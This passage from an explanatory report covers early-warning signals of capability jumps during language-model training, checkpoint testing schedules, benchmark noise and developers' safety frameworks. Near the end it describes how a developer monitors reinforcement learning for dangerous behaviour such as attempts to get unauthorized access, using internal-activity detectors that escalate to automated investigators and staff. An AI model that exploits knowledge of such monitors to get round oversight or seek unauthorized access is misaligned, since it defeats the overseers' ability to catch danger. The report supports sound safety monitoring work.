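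Optimizer instability would very likely disturb this signal, because a spike also changes the model's answers in ways a smooth linear rule can't predict. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues added the same amount of noise to models at different points in training. The models went about three times as far off course where the residual was high. A high residual may therefore mark a fragile period in training, whether or not a new ability is developing.

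### Indicators without measured error rates

The other well-known indicators come with evidence that they change at or before a transition, but without a tested false-alarm rate.

The **local learning coefficient** measures how many ways the weights can move without making the loss much worse. Around a minimum of the loss, there is a region of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, so a lower coefficient means a simpler model.

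To estimate the coefficient, a researcher starts from a checkpoint and takes a few hundred small, noisy steps, with a pull back towards the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these steps, multiplied by a constant. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the method throughout the training of a language model with 3 million weights and used plateaus in the coefficient to divide training into stages. The model learned pairs of tokens up to step 900, then common longer sequences up to step 6,500. The two parts of the copying circuit formed in the next two stages, before step 17,000.

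Unlike Howe's precursor, the coefficient can be used without knowing the mechanism in advance. But it only shows that something changed, and the researchers still had to find out what. Attention to the previous token also rose in the stage before the circuit formed, while the model was learning common sequences. This second use of previous-token attention is the kind that made Howe's precursor give a misleading signal, and here it occurred on ordinary text.

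In theory, the coefficient should be less sensitive than curvature to some harmless spikes. In the earlier two-weight example, the weights end up in a flatter part of the same valley after the spike. The curvature changes, but the coefficient is 1/2 everywhere along the valley floor.

The estimate is more vulnerable because it assumes that the checkpoint is near a minimum, which isn't true during a spike. The noisy steps could then reach a lower loss than the starting point, which would make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout their own runs, but found that settings suitable for the end of training can make the estimate diverge earlier. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and on how much the researcher smooths the curve. The smoothing uses data from the whole run, so the method as published can't provide a warning during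 training. Barez and colleagues point out that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

Compute is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Estimation for the main run took about 200 GPU-hours, but a reduced version took about 2 hours on Google's TPU processors. If compute grows in proportion to model size, as the team observed, a model with 7 billion weights would need nearly 5,000 TPU-hours for the same number of checkpoints.

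**Early oscillations in the loss.** In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied the training loss over the first 400 steps of small models learning arithmetic. They removed the slow trend and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations (the sum of their squared values). Across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, the settings that produced strong early oscillations were similar to the settings where the model generalized within 10,000 steps. The method predicts whether a model will grok but not when.

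Instability is a serious problem here because the signal is an oscillation of the loss. Notsawo and colleagues found that large learning rates increase oscillations without producing grokking, though these oscillations often occur after the first 400 steps. Their models also trained on all the examples at every step, whereas a language model trains on a different batch each time, and the differences between batches would add to the measured energy.

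**Spectral indicators** use the eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the model, which show how strongly its activity is concentrated in a few directions. Howe describes one by Hennick and Corlouer (2026), called a heat capacity after the quantity in physics. They tested it on four kinds of transition but reported no lead times or false-alarm rates. In physics, heat capacity reflects the size of fluctuations and peaks at a phase transition. If the indicator works similarly, it would probably also react to the fluctuations of an unstable optimizer.

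Howe's spectral probe for grokking shows the risk of trusting such indicators too soon. In validation, it signaled grokking with a lead of 34,200 steps, but in a planned confirmation test it raised false alarms on new runs that never generalized. It had mostly been detecting whether Howe had intervened in a run.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a more consistent result. In all 10 runs, a measure of how evenly the eigenvalues are spread fell below a fixed threshold before grokking, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Because every run grokked, we can't tell from them how often the measure would fall below the threshold without grokking following.

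Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives a threshold from the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of a model's internal vectors. In grokking, the model had passed this threshold by step 100, about 8,400 steps before its test accuracy moved. But the delay between crossing the threshold and generalizing depends heavily on weight decay. Without weight decay, none of three models generalized, so an alarm at the crossing would presumably have been false in all three. The largest eigenvalue also grows when the internal vectors get longer, as they do before some divergences, so the indicator may respond to instability too. Yang compares the eigenvalue with a second quantity that adapts to the data, which would correct for slow growth but perhaps not for a sudden jump.

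An unstable optimizer can also make it unclear when the transition happened. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a run with a high learning rate in which the model's accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay above it until step 11,900. An alarm at step 5,000 would be 4,100 steps late if the transition is dated to the first crossing, but 6,900 steps early if it is dated to when accuracy stayed above 98%.

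### Evidence from larger models

Howe's study has one author and covers one ability, and its controlled experiments use models with at most two layers. Evidence from larger models gives some support for the order of events but almost none for the error rates.

Howe checked public checkpoints from three model families. In OLMo-2, the precursor had formed by the 1-billion-token checkpoint, when the model could not yet copy. The model could copy by the next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens. The precursor also came first in Pythia and the original OLMo. But all five sets of Pythia checkpoints made the jump at the same token count, so they can't be used to test whether the precursor separates runs that jump early from runs that jump late.

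*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports an abrupt change in Pythia-1.4B between training steps 256 and 512, in two measures of how the model's internal state evolves from layer to layer. Step 512 is the last public checkpoint before copying appears in the smaller Pythia models that Howe tested. The change may therefore be another precursor to copying, though the researchers identified it after training had ended.

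*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights. The same ability appeared at very different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after an ability appeared and inserted them into the checkpoint just before. This restored most of the ability, which is strong evidence that the model had lacked it because it had not yet learned these patterns. The patterns and the ability appeared between the same two checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart, so any warning from monitoring the patterns would have been shorter than that.

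A precursor can also form in a large model that never acquires the full ability. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a task that requires a model to copy a label, select which label to retrieve, and determine when to withhold it. Both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models could already copy at the first checkpoint tested. The larger model could do the whole task by 630 billion tokens, but the smaller one still could not after 4 trillion. Copying would therefore have been a false alarm for the smaller model.

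A broader approach is to compare a model's progress with the order in which skills typically emerge. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that this order was fairly stable in models of 410 million to 13 billion weights, even across families trained on different data. The researchers could also predict how a model's performance on an untested task would develop by comparing its internal representation of that task with those of tested ones. They suggest using the order to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. This could reveal an unusual run, but it wouldn't show at which step the next skill will emerge.

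Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, and that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to large-scale pre-training. Better evidence would require blocked runs of large models. Deep Ignorance, a project described in their review, comes close. It trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological hazards, and the models did not acquire that knowledge. Such a model could serve as a blocked run for an alarm on dangerous biological knowledge, but a few of them would not be enough to establish a low false-alarm rate.

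## Testing checkpoints and deciding what an alarm should trigger

Even a good alarm is only evidence that a transition has happened or is coming. To find out whether the model has gained an ability, a developer has to test a checkpoint. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance which checkpoints to test and how to respond to the results.

### Tests on a schedule and tests after an alarm

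A developer can test checkpoints at fixed intervals or whenever a curve changes abruptly. A fixed schedule doesn't depend on the curve, so it can catch narrow abilities that barely change the total loss. But it can miss a transition that starts and ends between two tests. If a transition takes L steps and the developer tests every I steps, the chance that a test falls during it is L/I when L is less than I, and 100% otherwise.

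| Interval between tests | Transition of 100 steps | Transition of 500 steps | Transition of 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 steps | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 steps | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 5,000 steps | 2% | 10% | 50% |

If the K2 Team tested only its milestone checkpoints, which are usually 5,000 steps apart, nine out of ten transitions lasting 500 steps would fall entirely between two tests. In those cases, the team would discover the new ability an average of 2,250 steps after the transition ended. A test during the transition gives a warning only if the score rises gradually, because an all-or-nothing score may still be zero halfway through.

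Testing after an alarm focuses the tests on points where something seems to have happened, but it misses whatever the curve doesn't show. With the loss monitor described earlier, it would miss any ability that affects fewer than about one token in 370. Spikes also trigger tests, and testing during a spike can give misleading results. A checkpoint saved a hundred steps into the wide spike at step 84,114 would probably have done badly on every test, whatever the model had learned before. A developer should therefore wait until the loss has recovered, or test the last checkpoint before the spike.

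Confirming a gain also requires a checkpoint from before the change, which the team may be about to delete. An alarm should therefore first trigger an instruction to keep the checkpoints on either side of the change. Keeping them takes storage but no processor time, and the team can decide later whether to test them.

The two approaches work well together, with a schedule that guarantees a minimum number of tests and alarms that add more.

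Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests AI models for safety problems, argues that testing at that stage could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

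### How much scores vary between checkpoints

A model's test scores fluctuate during training even when its abilities hardly change. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 30 benchmarks, using several hundred open models with up to 32 billion weights. It defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last n checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores.

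On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of a model with a billion weights spanned 1.7 percentage points. If the scores were normally distributed, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for a single checkpoint and about 0.6 points for the difference between two. A monitor that required five standard errors, as in the earlier loss calculations, would not flag a gain of less than about 3 points. The 28-point drop of the K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion weights would be far outside noise of this size, although it was on a different benchmark.

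The team also trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks with noisier scores from one checkpoint to the next tended to have scores that varied more between these models (R² of 0.82 for the starting weights and 0.86 for the data order, where 1 would be a perfect match). A developer who can afford only one large run can therefore use its checkpoints to estimate which benchmarks are unreliable. This estimate uses checkpoints from the end of training, though. In the middle of a run with a high learning rate, the weights move more at each step, so the scores probably vary more too.

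Noise matters only relative to the differences a benchmark is meant to detect. Heineman and colleagues therefore divide a benchmark's signal by its noise. They define the signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average score. The table shows this signal-to-noise ratio for models with a billion weights, first for the usual score and then for bits per byte. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

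| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) | 9.8 | 35.9 |

With the usual score, the gap between the best and worst models on GSM8K barely exceeded one standard deviation of a single model's noise. Models this small solve few such problems, so a few lucky answers make a large difference. Bits per byte also measures progress on problems the model still gets wrong, which a monitor needs to detect an emerging ability early.

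Bits per byte does not always help, however. When the team used small models to predict a larger model's score, bits per byte reduced the error on 73% of the benchmarks, but on SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. A model may also write a correct program that differs from the reference answer, and bits per byte does not reflect that success.

### Averaging checkpoints and using larger tests

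Averaging the scores of several checkpoints reduces the noise, as averaging over steps does for the loss. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points and ten checkpoints on each side of an event, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18 points, so a gain of 0.9 points would pass the five-standard-error test. But averaging also delays detection, because ten checkpoints at intervals of 250 steps take about 2,500 steps to collect, and the first one after a sudden jump moves the new average by only a tenth of the jump. Checkpoints so close together may also share some of their noise, which would make averaging less effective.

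Heineman and colleagues found modest but fairly consistent benefits from averaging. They checked how often two small models ranked in the same order as two larger models trained on the same data. Averaging raised this rate from 68.9% to 71.3% for the mean score across all 30 benchmarks. At almost every stage of training, a running average of the scores also predicted which model would be better at the end more accurately than a single checkpoint did. These experiments compared different models, so they don't show how well averaging would reveal an abrupt gain within one run.

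A larger test set helps in a different way, by reducing the random change in score between checkpoints. Suppose that 10% of the answers change between two checkpoints, each as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. With N questions, the standard deviation of the change in score is √(0.1/N), which is 3.2 percentage points for 100 questions, 1 point for 1,000 and 0.3 points for 10,000. This calculation holds only if the answers change independently. If the model starts formatting its answers differently, many of them can go wrong together, and adding more questions of the same kind won't help.

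Adding bad questions can make a test worse. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full exam and predicted the ranking of larger models 2.6 percentage points more often. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in at least 5% of the questions in 20 MMLU subjects, and half of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. For someone watching a run, a few hundred carefully checked questions about the ability being tracked may be more useful than thousands of general ones.

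### What the developers' rules require

Some early safety frameworks set fixed intervals for testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 17 May 2024, aimed to test models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods. Anthropic set its interval at a fourfold increase, and its first policy, from 2023, applied the rule even in the middle of a run.

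Such intervals leave most of a run untested. While the training method stays the same, effective compute grows in proportion to the number of steps. In a run of 450,000 steps with a test at the end, a fourfold rule would put the previous test at step 112,500, leaving a gap of 337,500 steps. With a sixfold rule, the gap would be 375,000 steps.

Both companies' current policies have dropped the compute intervals. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, Anthropic promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A run as short as OPT-175B's could begin and end between two reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as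 a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) comes closer to testing during development. The company assesses "various checkpoints or versions of a model" as appropriate, and must carry out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It also sets alert thresholds, which should be reached before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company examines how close the danger is and plans a response, which may simply be to move the threshold. The framework sets no compute or time interval between assessments.

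Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) distinguishes High from Critical capability. According to OpenAI's announcement, a High system needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. The company can't follow that rule unless it tests for Critical capability before development ends. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws, but kept this framework as the foundation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage after pre-training in which the model tries tasks and the training program rewards good results.

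The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, dated 10 July 2025, calls for developers of the most advanced models to run light evaluations at appropriate trigger points during development and a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations of training compute as a threshold for its strictest duties. Pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per active weight and token.

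Neither Anthropic's nor Google's current framework uses the loss curve to decide when to test. In a newer proposal, from November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Each developer would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss trend. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on it.

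A limit of this kind applies to the level of the loss, so a spike of a few steps would hardly affect it. Changing the data would shift the loss, so developers would need to measure it on the same held-out text every time. As Kaplan points out, pre-training loss also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't show what a model learns in that stage.

### When an alarm justifies a test or a pause

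Let p be the probability that a transition is real, given that the alarm has gone off. Acting on a false alarm costs C_false, and ignoring a real transition costs C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice on average if

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which is the same as

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a missed transition does 500 units of harm, an unnecessary test 1 unit and an unnecessary pause in training 100 units. A test is worthwhile if the probability of a real transition, p, is above 1/501, or 0.2%, and a pause only if p is above 100/600, or about 17%. In the earlier estimates, which assumed five real transitions, a monitor that went off at every spike episode had a precision of about 1% to 3%, which is high enough to justify a test but far too low to justify a pause.

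Over a whole run, including the erased branches, the monitor would raise 376 false alarms. The total penalty would be 376 units for testing after each one and 37,600 for pausing after each one, compared with 2,500 for missing all five transitions.

On the same numbers, the developer may not need the alarm at all. Five transitions in 1,800 stretches of 250 steps give a probability of 0.28% per stretch before any alarm, which is already above the 0.2% needed to justify a test. The developer could therefore justify testing every checkpoint, which would take 1,800 units and would also catch abilities that the loss doesn't show. If the run contained only one transition, the probability would fall to 0.06% per stretch, and testing every checkpoint would no longer be worthwhile. Testing after an alarm would still be worthwhile, since the alarm's precision in that case was between 0.3% and 0.6%.

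All this assumes that the test finds every real transition. If it finds only one in ten, perhaps because it covers the wrong skills, the alarm precision needed to justify running the test rises from 0.2% to about 2%, so an alarm with 1% precision is no longer enough.

A test can also supply the evidence for a pause. Suppose it comes out positive for 90% of real transitions and 5% of false alarms. A positive result then multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 18. This raises the probability from 3% to 36%, well above the threshold for a pause, or from 1% to 15%, just below it. In the second case the developer should run another test, preferably with different questions, because the same questions could produce the same error.

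The conclusion depends heavily on the cost of a miss, which is the hardest number to estimate.

| Cost of a missed transition | Test (1 unit) worthwhile above | Pause (100 units) worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 1% | 50% |
| 500 units | 0.2% | 17% |
| 5,000 units | 0.02% | 2% |
| 50,000 units | 0.002% | 0.2% |

If a missed ability could lead to a catastrophe, even an alarm with 1% precision might justify a pause. A miss may do little harm if the next scheduled test would find the ability anyway, because it would only delay the discovery.

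OpenAI has adopted a rule that implies missing a real danger is much worse than pausing unnecessarily. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a system that monitors reinforcement learning and some other uses of its models for dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to get unauthorized access. The most urgent alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If 5% of the alerts that remain unresolved were real, for example, this rule would make sense only if a miss did at least 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause.

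OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its account. Its two main reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capability, not a change in the loss. That early evidence justified precautions and more tests before OpenAI had a firm classification. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that further evaluations then led the company to put Astra in the Critical category.

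### Staff who stop responding

The calculation treats a false alarm as one unnecessary test. But people who have investigated dozens of false alarms may take the next one less seriously, which would make a future miss more likely. If this added 10 units of expected harm to each false alarm, the threshold for a test would rise from 0.2% to 2.2%, and an alarm with a precision of 1% to 3% would be borderline.

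The evidence for this effect in training teams is thin. Axelsson expected security officers to start ignoring their alarms, but did not measure whether they did. Anthropic's experience is the closest practical example here, though it concerns workload. In October 2024, the company extended one of its testing intervals from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. If one round of tests every three months could do that, hundreds of alarms in a single run easily could too, unless the tests are automatic.

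Automation is probably the best remedy. In OpenAI's system, detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more, so people see only what is left. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors.

A loss monitor could work the same way, running an automatic test after every alarm and messaging staff only if the result is positive. With the test described above, the 376 false alarms would produce about 19 messages, and the five real transitions four or five more. About one message in five would then be real, compared with about one alarm in 75 before. The test would also have to be unaffected by the disturbance that set off the alarm. If a spike temporarily changed how the model wrote its answers, it could cause both a false alarm and a false positive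 on the test, and staff would receive more false messages than estimated here.
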